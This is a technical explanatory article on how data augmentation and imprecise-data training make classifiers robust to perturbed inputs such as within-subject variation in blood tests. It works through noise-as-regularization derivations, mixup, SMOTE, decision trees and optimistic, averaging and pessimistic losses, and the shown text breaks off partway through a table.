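# Data augmentation and imprecise-data training as ways to make classifiers robust to perturbed inputs

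## What robustness to perturbed inputs means

A classifier is a program that assigns a case to one of several classes based on measured features. One might, for example, estimate the probability of an infection from a routine blood test. Suppose a nurse draws a patient's blood at 8:00 and again at 8:30. The first sample contains 10.8 billion white cells per litre and the second 10.1 billion, while every other value stays the same. The classifier gives a probability of 0.53 for the first sample and 0.48 for the second. The hospital counts anything above 0.5 as positive, so the diagnosis changes from infected to not infected, although the patient's illness has not changed in half an hour.

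The drop in the white-cell count is an input perturbation, meaning a change in the feature values given to a classifier that leaves the true class unchanged. A classifier is robust to a given kind of perturbation if its predictions stay correct under it. Two families of methods change the training data to make classifiers more robust. Data augmentation adds synthetic variants of each example, usually with the original label. Imprecise-data training replaces each exact example with a set or distribution of possible values. Researchers usually test both against simulated noise, and the main uncertainty is whether the gains carry over to the noise and shift that occur in real use.

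The problem is older than modern machine learning. In a thesis on programs that interpret electrocardiograms, Schijvenaars noted that diagnostically irrelevant differences between two recordings made minutes apart could produce an entirely different interpretation. *Everything is Varied* (Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which computer readings of electrocardiograms taken one minute apart differed grossly in 4 of 10 cases.

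### How a classifier is trained and tested

Developers build a classifier from training data, a collection of examples whose true class they know. Write *xᵢ* for the features of example *i*, *yᵢ* for its class and *h* for a candidate model. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how wrong the prediction *h(xᵢ)* is. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing, from some family of models, the one with the smallest average loss on the *n* training examples:

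(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*h(xᵢ)*, *yᵢ*)

The practical measure of a classifier is its true risk, the expected loss on new cases. Developers estimate it on test data kept out of training. The training loss can be far below the true risk, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the training data. Regularisation is any change to training that favours simpler or smoother models over the closest fit to that data. Data augmentation and imprecise-data training can both be understood as forms of regularisation.

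The formula treats each *xᵢ* as exact. The patient above enters the training data with a count of 10.8, and the average loss does not reflect that 10.1 was about as likely a result.

The AUC, a common measure of performance, is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold that turns a score into a diagnosis.

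### Four threats

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) identified eight concepts of robustness in 274 publications. Four concern the data: input perturbations, missing values, unreliable labels and classes of very unequal size. Two concern how developers choose features and how they specify and train the model. The other two are robustness to outside populations or settings and robustness to deliberate attacks. The review uses "input perturbations" for changes that arise, generally unintentionally, while the input is being acquired, measured, handled or pre-processed. This was the most common concept, accounting for 27% of the 526 combinations of medical field, data, model and concept extracted from the publications.

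The review orders its concepts by the stage of a model's life cycle at which they occur. For judging a remedy, it is more useful to distinguish four cases by how the input values change: random measurement noise, a systematic offset, distribution shift, and a worst-case perturbation. The differences are easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and predicts the positive class if the total exceeds a threshold.

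Random measurement noise varies from one measurement to the next and averages to zero, so it raises some patients' scores and lowers others'. Averaging repeated measurements reduces it, and so does giving less weight to features that fluctuate a lot.

A systematic offset, such as one from a miscalibrated instrument, adds the same amount to everyone's value. All of the linear classifier's scores then shift by the same amount, so the ranking of patients and the AUC do not change, but patients close to the threshold cross it, all in the same direction. Repeating the measurement on the same instrument does not remove the offset.

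Glehr, Kronenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Superior precision of clinical predictions after CD3-relativisation to align flow cytometry data*, observed something similar with real blood. They split samples after staining and ran the halves on two flow cytometers, machines that characterise single cells by their fluorescence. Their classifiers predicted whether a donor had antibodies against cytomegalovirus, a common virus. The AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 across instruments, but the predicted probabilities for the same donors shifted systematically and were less extreme on the machine that had not supplied the training data. Agreement between the two machines was between 0.87 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then corrected the measurements, without adding noise in training, by rescaling each fluorescence channel against a stable marker in the same sample. This raised agreement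 to at least 0.96 and left the AUC about the same.

Tests of robustness sometimes blur the distinction between random and systematic error. Chuah, Kruger and colleagues (2022), in *Framework for Testing Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Classifiers*, describe systematic error as drift and batch effects, but simulate it by adding random values with a mean of zero. They also add the noise before splitting the data into training and test sets, so both contain it. A classifier could pass such a test and still fail on data from an instrument that reads 5% too high.

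Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. An offset is technically one form of it, but the term also covers changes that recalibration cannot undo, such as different patients, a different share of sick people, or a new variant of a virus. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* (Roland, Böck and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect at one Austrian hospital. The model that did best under later testing, an ensemble of decision trees, had an AUC of 0.96 when the researchers split all patients at random, including many from before the pandemic. The AUC was 0.92 when they tested only on patients from 2020, and 0.81 when they trained on data up to October 2020 and tested on November and December. The first drop probably reflects a harder comparison, since patients whom doctors send for a COVID-19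 test resemble one another whether or not they are infected. The second reflects the passage of time. Roland and colleagues recommend frequent retraining with more weight on recent cases, which is sensible against drift but does not make the model classify two blood samples from one patient the same way.

In the worst case, an adversary chooses the perturbation. Balendran and colleagues define adversarial attacks as deliberate alterations of the input meant to change the prediction, and consider them something that developers and testers produce rather than something clinics encounter. The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. For a linear classifier with *d* features, an adversary limited to a perturbation of fixed length points it along the weights, which moves the score as far as possible. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction typically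 moves the score only 1/√*d* as far, which is a tenth as far with 100 features. Good results against random noise are therefore little evidence of robustness to an adversary. A classifier that withstands every perturbation up to some size also withstands noise and offsets of that size, but this guarantee does not cover a new hospital population, which is not a small perturbation of the old one.

### Within-subject variation

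For blood tests, much of the everyday noise is within-subject variation, meaning differences between repeated measurements of the same person. Some of this variation is biological, because the concentration of a substance or cell type fluctuates around a set point characteristic of that person. The rest is analytical, because an instrument can return different values for the same tube of blood.

Laboratories express both as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. Campagner and colleagues give a worked example with simulated white-cell counts, in billions per litre, for a patient who gives blood three times and whose samples the laboratory measures twice each:

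| Draw | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.76 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 8.55 | 7.19 |
| 3 | 5.46 | 5.44 |

The mean of the six values is 6.69 and their standard deviation is 1.06, so the total CV is 1.06/6.69, or 15.9%. For the analytical part, one takes the standard deviation within each pair (0.005, 0.68 and 0.01) and averages the three, which gives 0.23, a CV of 3.5%. The biological part is what remains. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so it equals √(1.06² − 0.23²) = 1.04, a CV of 15.5%. (The paper prints 1.07, which cannot be right because it exceeds the total.) In general:

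total CV = √(analytical CV² + biological CV²)

Three draws are too few for a reliable estimate, and the analytical part here depends almost entirely on the one pair that disagrees. Zhai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of water intake on routine laboratory test parameters in healthy adults*, did the same with real people, drawing blood from 38 healthy students five times in one morning, at half-hour intervals, and measuring every sample twice. For white cells the analytical CV was 2.6% and the biological CV 5.8%, which combine to 6.4%. By their calculation, a count has to fall by 13.7% or rise by 15.9% before the change can be distinguished from ordinary variation over such a short time. The count of the patient at the start fell by 6.5%, less than half the required drop.

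The amount of variation depends on the time scale. A European reference database, which mostly holds data from different days, gives a biological CV of 11.1% for white cells. Adding the same analytical part brings the total to 11.4%, nearly twice the figure for a single morning. A better analyser would hardly help, since removing the analytical part would only lower the total to 11.1%. Variation also differs between features. Coskun's *Are Your Laboratory Data Reproducible?* gives a within-subject biological CV of 0.5% for sodium and 33.7% for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Simulating this noise by perturbing all features by the same percentage will therefore be badly wrong for sodium, C-reactive protein or both.

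How patients are prepared is another source of perturbation. In a second group of 33 students, Zhai and colleagues found that the average white-cell count was 9.5% lower an hour after the students drank half a litre of water. If one ward lets patients drink before the blood draw and another does not, the difference between their counts will look more like an offset than random noise.

Campagner and colleagues point out that adding patients who are each measured once to the training data helps only marginally, because a single measurement does not show how much a person's values vary. Researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly.

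### The two remedies on one record

For the patient with a white-cell count of 10.8 and the label "infected", a total CV of 11.4% means a standard deviation of about 1.2 around that count.

Under data augmentation, the developer draws random values from a distribution with this spread, such as 12.3, 9.7, 11.1 and 8.9, and adds them to the training data as new records labeled "infected". The developer also adds noise to the other features according to their own CVs, then trains the classifier as before on the larger dataset.

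Imprecise-data training keeps one record but replaces the measured value with a range, for example 8.3 to 13.3, which is two standard deviations either side of that value. The loss can vary across the range, so the developer also has to choose whether to use the smallest, mean or largest loss.

With either method, the developer supplies the size and shape of the noise, and training cannot correct a wrong guess. For example, a developer who considered only the analytical CV of 2.6% would set a range of 10.2 to 11.4, which excludes the 10.1 measured in the same patient half an hour later. Campagner and colleagues tried both methods on COVID-19 blood tests with simulated within-subject variation, so they chose the noise model themselves.

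### Average accuracy and flipped predictions

Most studies report accuracy or AUC on perturbed test data. The patient with two blood draws wants to know whether the prediction changes between them, and average accuracy is a poor measure of that. Suppose a classifier is correct for 800 of 1,000 patients on each draw, so its accuracy is 80% both times. The predictions might all have stayed the same, or 400 might have changed, if all 200 patients with a wrong prediction received a right one and 200 others went from right to wrong.

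The flip rate is the share of predictions that change class under perturbation. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) reports a flip rate for chest X-ray classifiers by comparing each original prediction with the prediction averaged over nuisance variables, which should not affect the diagnosis. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was as high as 0.29 for models trained on one large image collection and about 0.15 for some trained on another. These figures show how many predictions can be close enough to a threshold to cross it, although they are not flip rates for repeated measurements.

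The flip rate has to be read together with accuracy, because a program that calls every patient healthy has a flip rate of zero but misses every sick patient. The flip rate also depends on how many patients in the test group are borderline, so rates from different populations are hard to compare.

Predictions are least stable for borderline patients. In logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, a change in the sum that moves a probability from 0.50 to 0.55 moves one of 0.90 only to 0.92. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found a similar pattern when the variation came from retraining on resampled data. With 500 training cases, one neural network's predictions for the same patient spread over an interval 0.49 wide when the true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5, and 0.21 wide when it was below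 0.1. With 5,000 cases, both intervals were less than half as wide, but predictions for patients at mid-range risk were still the least stable. A single figure for overall performance does not show these differences, and Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, hold that a confidence interval around it does not describe the uncertainty of one patient's result.

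Laboratory medicine has long dealt with uncertainty in single tests by repeating the measurement. Coskun warns that one result near a decision limit can lead to a misdiagnosis, and proposes calling a value high only if the mean of *n* samples exceeds the limit by more than 1.65 × total CV/√*n*, with the CV taken as a percentage of the mean. When day-to-day variation is included, a patient whose white-cell count averages 10.8, against a limit of 10, would need seven separate blood draws to meet this criterion.

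## How training on synthetic variants regularises a classifier

Adding noisy copies of the training records makes a model less sensitive to its inputs, and when the noise is small one can work out by how much. The calculation starts from the average training loss, which normally uses only the measured values. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, spread each example over a neighbourhood and averaged the loss over that neighbourhood:

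(1/*n*) Σ ∫ ℓ(*h(x)*, *yᵢ*) d*Pᵢ(x)*

The vicinal risk is the average loss when each training input *xᵢ* is replaced by random draws from a distribution *Pᵢ* centred on *xᵢ*, with the label *yᵢ* unchanged. *Pᵢ* can be, for example, a Gaussian with variance σ² in every feature. When σ = 0, the vicinal risk equals the ordinary training loss.

For most models the integral has no simple formula, so developers estimate it by sampling. For the patient with a white-cell count of 10.8, the mean loss over the four noisy copies (12.3, 9.7, 11.1 and 8.9) is an unbiased estimate of that patient's term. Training on noisy copies therefore minimises an estimate of the vicinal risk.

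If the loss counts errors, the vicinal risk is the classifier's error rate on the training patients under matched noise (test noise from the same model as the training noise). For a linear classifier, each patient's contribution depends on their distance from the decision boundary relative to σ. If a patient is on the correct side, 16% of their noisy copies cross the boundary at a distance of 1σ, 2.3% at 2σ and 0.1% at 3σ. As σ shrinks, the patients closest to the boundary dominate the total. Chapelle and colleagues cite a proof that when a linear boundary can separate the classes, the best boundary approaches the widest-margin boundary as σ shrinks. A support vector machine finds this same widest-margin boundary.

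For squared loss and an unrestricted model, the minimiser's prediction at *x* is exactly the average of all the training labels, weighted by the noise density at each example's distance from *x*. This holds at any noise level. Suppose the training data consist of an infected patient with a count of 10 and an uninfected one with a count of 8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.2. At a count of 9.5, the infected patient has twice the weight of the other, so the prediction is 0.67. More noise gives distant patients more influence and makes the prediction curve smoother.

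Practical models are more restricted than this. Chapelle and colleagues expected success to depend on how well the neighbourhoods approximate the true distribution of cases and on how restricted the family of models is. They thought strength in one could make up for weakness in the other, but had no full theory of this. Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018) later studied bounds on how well models trained this way generalise, and their results supported the original argument.

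### From noise to a penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that small input noise acts like an extra term in the loss. Take one example and write *L(x)* = ℓ(*h(x)*, *y*) for its loss as a function of the input. Add noise ε that is independent across features, with mean zero and variance σ² in each. A Taylor expansion gives

*L*(*x* + ε) ≈ *L(x)* + ε·∇*L(x)* + ½ εᵀ*H(x)*ε

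where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *L*. Now average over the noise. The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, the products of noise in different features also average to zero, while each squared noise value averages to σ². This leaves

average of *L*(*x* + ε) ≈ *L(x)* + (σ²/2) tr *H(x)*

The trace, tr *H*, is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each feature, so noise raises the training loss where the loss curves upwards. Suppose the loss is 0.2 at the measured value, 0.5 one step above it and 0.1 one step below. The average loss at the two neighbouring points is 0.3, which is 0.1 higher than at the measured value. Averaging cancels the effect of the slope, so this increase comes from the curvature.

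For squared loss, *L* = (*h* − *y*)², and differentiating twice gives an added term of

σ²(‖∇*h*‖² + (*h* − *y*)Δ*h*)

where Δ*h* is the sum of the second derivatives of the model's output. (Bishop's paper prints an extra factor of ½ on the second part, which the expansion does not produce. Oberman (2019), in *Partial Differential Equation Regularization for Supervised Machine Learning*, has the correct factor.)

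The first part penalises steep predictions, as intended. The second part is awkward because it has no lower limit. Where the prediction is above the label, for example, bending the curve further downwards keeps reducing this part. Bishop showed that the second part drops out under certain conditions. Without noise, the best prediction under squared loss is the mean label of all cases with the same *x*, and small noise moves this optimum only by an amount of order σ². At the optimum, the average of *h* − *y* over these cases is therefore of order σ², and the second part contributes only at order σ⁴. Individual labels can still be far from the prediction, for example when the labels are 0 and 1 and the prediction is 0.6.

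The argument holds only if the noise is small, the model is flexible enough to reproduce the mean label, and there is enough data for the labels around each *x* to average out. The last condition is doubtful for a few hundred patients with dozens of blood values each, since no two patients have the same *x*. The argument is unnecessary for a linear model, because its second derivatives are zero.

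### Linear least squares

For a linear model with squared loss, the result is exact at any noise level. The average of (*y* − *w*·(*x* + ε))² over the noise is

(*y* − *w*·*x*)² + σ²‖*w*‖²

The added term is the penalty of ridge regression, an older method that shrinks the weights directly.

In a simple example, a model predicts a label *y* as *wx* from a single feature *x*. Both variables have mean zero, the mean of *x*² is 1 and the mean of *xy* is 0.6. The average squared loss is *w*² − 1.2*w* plus a constant, which is smallest at *w* = 0.6. Adding noise with variance σ² = 0.25 to *x* increases the loss by 0.25*w*², and the minimum of 1.25*w*² − 1.2*w* is at *w* = 0.48. Both a given measurement error and a given real difference between patients now move the prediction by a fifth less.

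If the features are uncorrelated, adding noise of variance σ² to each one shrinks the weights of low-variance features proportionally more. A feature with variance *v* keeps *v*/(*v* + σ²) of its weight. With σ² = 0.25, a feature with variance 4 keeps 94% of its weight and one with variance 0.25 keeps half.

If the noise differs between features, the penalty becomes Σσ*ⱼ*²*wⱼ*². When the noise on feature *j* has a fixed coefficient of variation *cⱼ*, its standard deviation is proportional to the measured value, and the penalty on that feature is *cⱼ*² × (mean of *xⱼ*²) × *wⱼ*². *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) derived a penalty of the same form for dropout, which sets each feature to zero with probability δ during training and scales up the values that remain. In linear regression the two methods are equivalent when *c*² = δ/(1 − δ). Adding noise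 with the 33.7% variation that Coskun gives for C-reactive protein is therefore like setting that value to zero in one record in ten. For sodium, with a variation of 0.5%, the equivalent is one record in 40,000.

### Logistic regression

For logistic regression with score *z* = *w*·*x* + *b* and predicted probability *p*, the loss is log(1 + e*ᶻ*) − *yz*. The label appears only in the second term, which is linear in the score and so averages out under noise. The second derivative of the first term is *p*(1 − *p*), and the approximate penalty for one example is

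(σ²/2) *p*(1 − *p*)‖*w*‖²

Wager and colleagues pointed out that because the penalty does not depend on the labels, one can also estimate it from unlabelled records.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so noise has about 25 times as much effect on a borderline case as on a very confident one. The loss curves as a function of the score around *p* = 0.5, so the increases and decreases caused by noise do not cancel there. They do cancel when the model is confident, whether it is right or wrong, because the loss is then almost a straight line.

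Training can therefore lower the noise penalty either by shrinking the weights or by moving predictions away from 0.5. A ridge penalty falls only when the weights shrink, so the two penalties are similar but no longer equivalent.

The approximation gets worse as the noise grows. The table compares it with the exact penalty, calculated for Gaussian noise in the score:

| Predicted probability | Standard deviation of noise in the score | Approximate penalty | Exact penalty |
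|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 |
| 0.993 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.031 |

When the noise is large, the approximate formula overstates the penalty on borderline cases and understates it on confident ones, as Wager and colleagues also reported. The discrepancy can be more serious for dropout, where, according to *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014), the approximate penalty falls exponentially with confidence but the exact penalty does not fall.

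### Transformations other than noise

Developers of image classifiers usually rotate, crop or blur their training images. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu et al., 2019) extends the analysis to such transformations. It covers classifiers that take a weighted sum of features φ(*x*) computed from the input. These include kernel classifiers, which score a new case by its similarity to the training cases.

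They found that training on transformed copies has two effects. To a first approximation, it is like training on the average of φ over those copies, which cancels out details that the transformation changes. The second-order correction is a penalty on the variance of the score across copies of the same example. With Gaussian noise and φ(*x*) = *x*, the average is the original input, so the first effect disappears and the second is the penalty derived above.

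Dao and colleagues checked the approximation by training kernel classifiers on handwritten digits and testing them on randomly rotated ones. Accuracy was 96.1% without augmentation and 97.6% with rotated copies. Averaging the features of the copies, instead of training on each copy separately, also gave 97.6%. In a small neural network, the first-order approximation gave results very close to training without augmentation, which suggests that the variance penalty matters more when a model learns its own features.

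The theory also covers nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the closest training points. With unlimited augmented copies and neighbours, the classifier becomes a weighted vote among the original examples, with weights given by a similarity function that depends only on the transformations.

*Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (Hernández-García and König, 2018) argues against treating augmentation as the same kind of regulariser as a weight penalty, because augmentation does not reduce the range of functions a model can represent. The distinction matters little for small Gaussian noise, where both methods minimise nearly the same objective, as the paper acknowledges. The argument is stronger for transformations based on knowledge of the subject. For example, training on rotated digits teaches a model that rotation leaves the class unchanged,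 which a weight penalty does not.

### Mixup, SMOTE and learned generators

Training on noisy copies of an input assumes that the input's label remains correct throughout its neighbourhood. Other methods create points further from the originals and need stronger assumptions.

Mixup blends pairs of examples and their labels. It draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and creates the input λ*xᵢ* + (1 − λ)*xⱼ* with the label λ*yᵢ* + (1 − λ)*yⱼ*. With λ = 0.7, an infected patient with a white-cell count of 12 and an uninfected one with a count of 7 produce a synthetic patient with a count of 10.5 and a label of 0.7. The method relies on the assumption that the probability of infection changes roughly linearly between any two patients, including very different ones, which can be badly wrong. If an illness can either raise or lower the count, averaging a sick patient at 18 with another at 2 gives a count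 of 10 that is labelled as certainly sick, although 10 may be typical of healthy people.

SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) addresses classes of unequal size. It picks an example from the rarer class, finds its nearest neighbours within that class, and places a new point, also labelled as minority, at random on the line to one of them. SMOTE assumes that the space between two nearby minority cases also belongs to the minority. This fails where the classes overlap, because the line may pass through a region where most cases belong to the majority class. SMOTE also changes the share of each class, which changes the predicted probabilities. If infected patients make up 10% of the original data and half of the augmented data, the odds in the model's predictions rise roughly ninefold, and a patient whose risk is 0.10 gets a prediction of about 0.5. A developer who needs probabilities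 has to correct for this.

Learned generators, such as generative adversarial networks and diffusion models, train on the original records and produce new ones, usually for a specified class. They can preserve relationships between variables that independent noise breaks. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, for example, rise and fall together, so adding separate noise to each can create combinations that hardly ever occur in real patients. Using a generator assumes that it has learned the distribution of each class, including near the boundary, where label errors do the most damage. Because the generator learns only from the original patients, a thousand synthetic records provide less information than a thousand new patients would. Synthetic records also cannot replace repeated measurements of the same person.

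### Mixup and noise in least squares

Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, worked out the effects of combining these methods in linear least squares. Most surprisingly, they found that mixup on its own does not change the fitted model.

The reason is that the residual of a blended point, the difference between its label and the prediction, is the same blend of the two original residuals. Write *c* for the average of λ(1 − λ). Averaging the squared residual over all pairs and all values of λ gives

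(1 − 2*c*) × (mean squared residual) + 2*c* × (mean residual)²

If the model has an intercept, the ordinary least-squares solution has a mean residual of zero. It therefore minimises both terms at once, so mixup leaves the solution unchanged.

When mixup is applied before Gaussian noise, the noise penalty stays at σ²‖*w*‖² while the data term shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*c*. This gives the same model as noise alone with a variance of σ²/(1 − 2*c*). If λ is uniform between 0 and 1, *c* is 1/6 and the effective variance is 1.5 times as large. In the earlier example, the effective variance rises from 0.25 to 0.375, and the slope falls from 0.48 to 0.44. If the noise is added first, mixup averages it along with the data, so both terms shrink by the same factor and the slope stays at 0.48.

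Hanselle and colleagues also showed that the first result does not extend to other losses or models. One counterexample fits logistic regression to eight cases, where a quarter of those at *x* = −1 and three quarters of those at *x* = 1 are positive. Ordinary training reproduces these proportions exactly, with a slope of log 3, or 1.10. When mixup blends points across the two groups, their labels lie on average on a straight line between the proportions. The logistic curve bends away from that line, so mixup lowers the slope.

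The other counterexample keeps squared loss but predicts *b* + *wx*². With *b* = 0 and *w* = 1, the model perfectly fits the three data points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Blending the outer two equally gives (0, 1), which contradicts the real point (0, 0), so mixup pulls the model away from the perfect fit. The hypothetical illness that either raises or lowers the white-cell count has the same problem. The least-squares result therefore gives no reason to expect mixup to be harmless, or useless, in a neural network.

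### Decision trees

Many classifiers for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees, including the best COVID-19 model of Roland and colleagues. A tree asks a series of questions such as "is the white-cell count above 10.5?" and gives the same prediction to all cases that end in the same leaf. Its output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them. The derivative is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jumps, so the Taylor formula gives a penalty of zero at nearly every training point. (Gradient boosting uses gradients with respect to the prediction, not the input, so this applies to boosted trees too.)

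Noise affects a decision tree by changing the class counts used to choose its splits. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.2, about 40% of the copies of a patient with a count of 10.8 fall below a threshold of 10.5. A split that perfectly separated the original patients no longer separates the copies perfectly, and a threshold that isolates one unusual patient loses much of its advantage. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data*, describe the general effect for neural networks, which in effect learn the original target function blurred by the noise distribution. A tree can only approximate this blurred curve with steps, so a patient next to a threshold can still change class after a tiny perturbation. Averaging many trees with different thresholds makes the steps smaller.

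Noisy copies can also interfere with a decision tree's own regularisation. Developers often require a minimum number of training records per leaf, so that no prediction depends on only one or two patients. If the minimum is five and each patient appears ten times, a leaf can meet the minimum with copies of a single patient. Unless the developer raises the minimum in proportion to the number of copies, the tree may fit individual patients more closely than it did without augmentation.

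### Finitely many copies

The formulas above average over all possible noise, whereas a real training set contains a limited number of copies and usually the original as well. Hagiwara (2022), in *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies*, analysed this for linear regression. If training draws *K* new noisy copies of the data in each pass and also uses the original, the average penalty is

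σ² × *K*/(*K* + 1) × ‖*w*‖²

because the original contributes no noise. In the example with σ² = 0.25, the slope is on average about 0.53 with one copy and 0.50 with four, and it approaches 0.48 as the number grows.

The regularising effect also depends on whether training draws new noise in each pass or creates the noisy copies once and reuses them. In one of Hagiwara's simulations, with 20 examples and 100 features, training with new noise closely followed ridge regression, but training with fixed copies did not, because the model overfitted the noise. Two fixed copies of each example bring the total to 60 records, which 100 weights can fit exactly. The weights then cancel the 40 particular perturbations in the training data but may remain sensitive to others. With 15 features, the two approaches had similar regularising effects.

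Drawing new noise in every pass avoids this problem but takes more computation. Reed and colleagues noted that training with noise needs many more presentations of the data to average out the randomness. Neural networks already pass over the data many times, so drawing new noise each time is easy. Standard tree methods work from a fixed table, so they are usually trained on fixed copies.

The noise can also vary during training. In *How Data Augmentation affects Optimization for Linear Regression*, Hanin and Sun (2020) studied models with more features than examples, where infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Ordinary gradient descent never changes the part of the weights that has no effect on the training predictions, so that part keeps its starting value. Noise shrinks it. If the noise and the step size both decrease to zero on a suitable schedule, training converges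 to the perfect fit with the smallest weights. If they decrease too quickly, some of that starting value remains.

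## How training on deliberately imprecise examples works

A developer who replaces exact values with ranges, distributions or fuzzy sets also has to choose how to calculate the loss when an example allows many values.

### The smallest loss over a range

Hüllermeier (2013), in *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, proposed taking the smallest loss that any of the allowed values would give. If a record allows the feature values in a set *X* and the labels in a set *Y*, its generalised loss under a model *h* is

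min ℓ(*h(x)*, *y*) over all *x* in *X* and *y* in *Y*

Training minimises the average of this loss over the records. It also selects the most plausible exact value for each record, the one with the smallest loss under the final model. Hüllermeier calls this data disambiguation.

Suppose a developer fits a straight line to outcomes of exactly 1 at input 1, exactly 3 at input 3, and somewhere between 1 and 4 at input 2. The line *y* = *x* passes through both exact points and crosses the interval, so its loss is zero, and the disambiguated value at input 2 is 2. An older approach, the extension principle of fuzzy set theory, fits a separate model to every possible value and keeps them all. With least squares, this gives every line from *y* = *x* − 0.33 to *y* = *x* + 0.67. Hüllermeier objected that the extension principle treats these lines as equally plausible, although a value of 2 fits the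 assumption of a straight line much better than a value of 4.

A fuzzy set gives each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which here expresses how plausible the value is. The level cut at α contains all values with a membership of at least α, so it is an ordinary range that narrows as α rises. To extend the loss to fuzzy sets, Hüllermeier takes the smallest loss within each level cut and averages the results over all α from 0 to 1.

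For example, an outcome's membership might fall linearly from 1 at the measured value to 0 at a distance δ. With absolute error as the loss, a prediction that is off by *e* has a generalised loss of *e*²/(2δ) if *e* is at most δ, and *e* − δ/2 if it is larger. This is the Huber loss, which statisticians already used because it is less sensitive to outliers than squared error. A plain interval of ±δ gives a loss of zero inside it and *e* − δ outside, which is the loss used in support vector regression.

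Averaging over α is only one way to rank models. One model may have the smaller loss on narrow level cuts and another on wide ones, so neither is better at every level. *Comments on Learning from imprecise and fuzzy observations* (Sánchez, 2014) discusses how to order such fuzzy losses. It also covers models based on the extension principle and possible connections between disambiguation and imputation (filling in missing data). Hüllermeier's *Rejoinder on "Learning from imprecise and fuzzy observations"* (2014) appeared in the same journal issue.

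Dubois (2014) pointed out in *On various ways of tackling incomplete information in statistics* that a perfect fit becomes easier as the intervals get wider. A perfect fit then shows only that the model might agree with the true values, and several models may fit equally well. If the two exact outcomes in the example also became intervals of ±1, the flat line *y* = 2 would have zero loss, just like *y* = *x*.

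### Missing knowledge and deliberate imprecision

Hüllermeier's argument for using the smallest loss applies to data that are imprecise because the exact value is unknown. If a laboratory reports a concentration only as "below 5", the sample still had one actual concentration, and it makes sense to look for the value that fits best with everything else. Hüllermeier calls this the epistemic view of a set. Under the ontic view, the set itself is the true value. For example, a day's sunshine may be better described by a set of times than by a single number.

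The white-cell count of 10.8 from the earlier example is different, since the analyser reported an exact number and the developer widens it on purpose. Lu and Hüllermeier (2015), in *Locally weighted regression through data imprecisiation*, did this to reduce the influence of selected examples. Locally weighted regression predicts an outcome by fitting a line in which similar cases count more. They replaced each exact outcome with an interval, making it wider for less similar cases, and then alternated between two steps:

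1. Fit a line to the current outcome values, starting with the measured ones.
2. Move each value to the point in its interval that is closest to the line.

The procedure converges to the line with the smallest generalised loss. On seven benchmark datasets, its errors did not differ significantly from those of ordinary weighting. *Robustifying Machine Learning through Weakening Supervision* (Lienen, 2023) gives a broader reason for discarding precision. An exact label can be wrong, and replacing it with a set of possible labels is less precise but more likely to include the true one.

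Within-subject variation does not fit this reasoning well. A patient's white-cell count really is 10.8 at one time and 10.1 at another, so there is no single correct value to recover. Hüllermeier states that the fuzzy set should describe what is known about the one value that occurred, not the distribution it came from. Dubois suggests treating a set as ontic if it captures the essence of the issue under study, which seems closer to the case of a patient whose values fluctuate. A classifier for such a patient should be right for most values in the range, but the smallest loss over that range can be zero even if the classifier is right for only one.

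### Optimistic, averaging and pessimistic losses

The optimistic loss is the smallest loss over the allowed values, the averaging loss is the mean, and the pessimistic loss is the largest. The three losses can lead to very different classifiers, for example when training a linear classifier with hinge loss.

Let the label *y* be 1 or −1. The margin of a record is *m* = *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*), which is positive if the classifier is right and grows with the distance from the decision boundary. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − *m*). If feature *j* can lie anywhere within ±δ*ⱼ* of its measured value, moving it changes the margin by at most δ*ⱼ*|*wⱼ*|. With all features free to move, the margin can rise or fall by at most *D* = Σδ*ⱼ*|*wⱼ*|. This gives

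optimistic loss = max(0, 1 − *m* − *D*)

pessimistic loss = max(0, 1 − *m* + *D*)

If *w* = (2, −1), δ = (0.2, 0.1) and the margin at the measured values is 0.5, then *D* = 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, and the margin can be anything from 0 to 1. The precise loss is 0.5, the optimistic loss is 0 and the pessimistic loss is 1. If all points in the box of possible values are equally likely, the averaging loss is also 0.5, because the hinge is a straight line between margins of 0 and 1, so the increases and decreases cancel.

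The table adds records with other margins under the same classifier:

| Margin at the measured values | Precise loss | Optimistic loss | Averaging loss | Pessimistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
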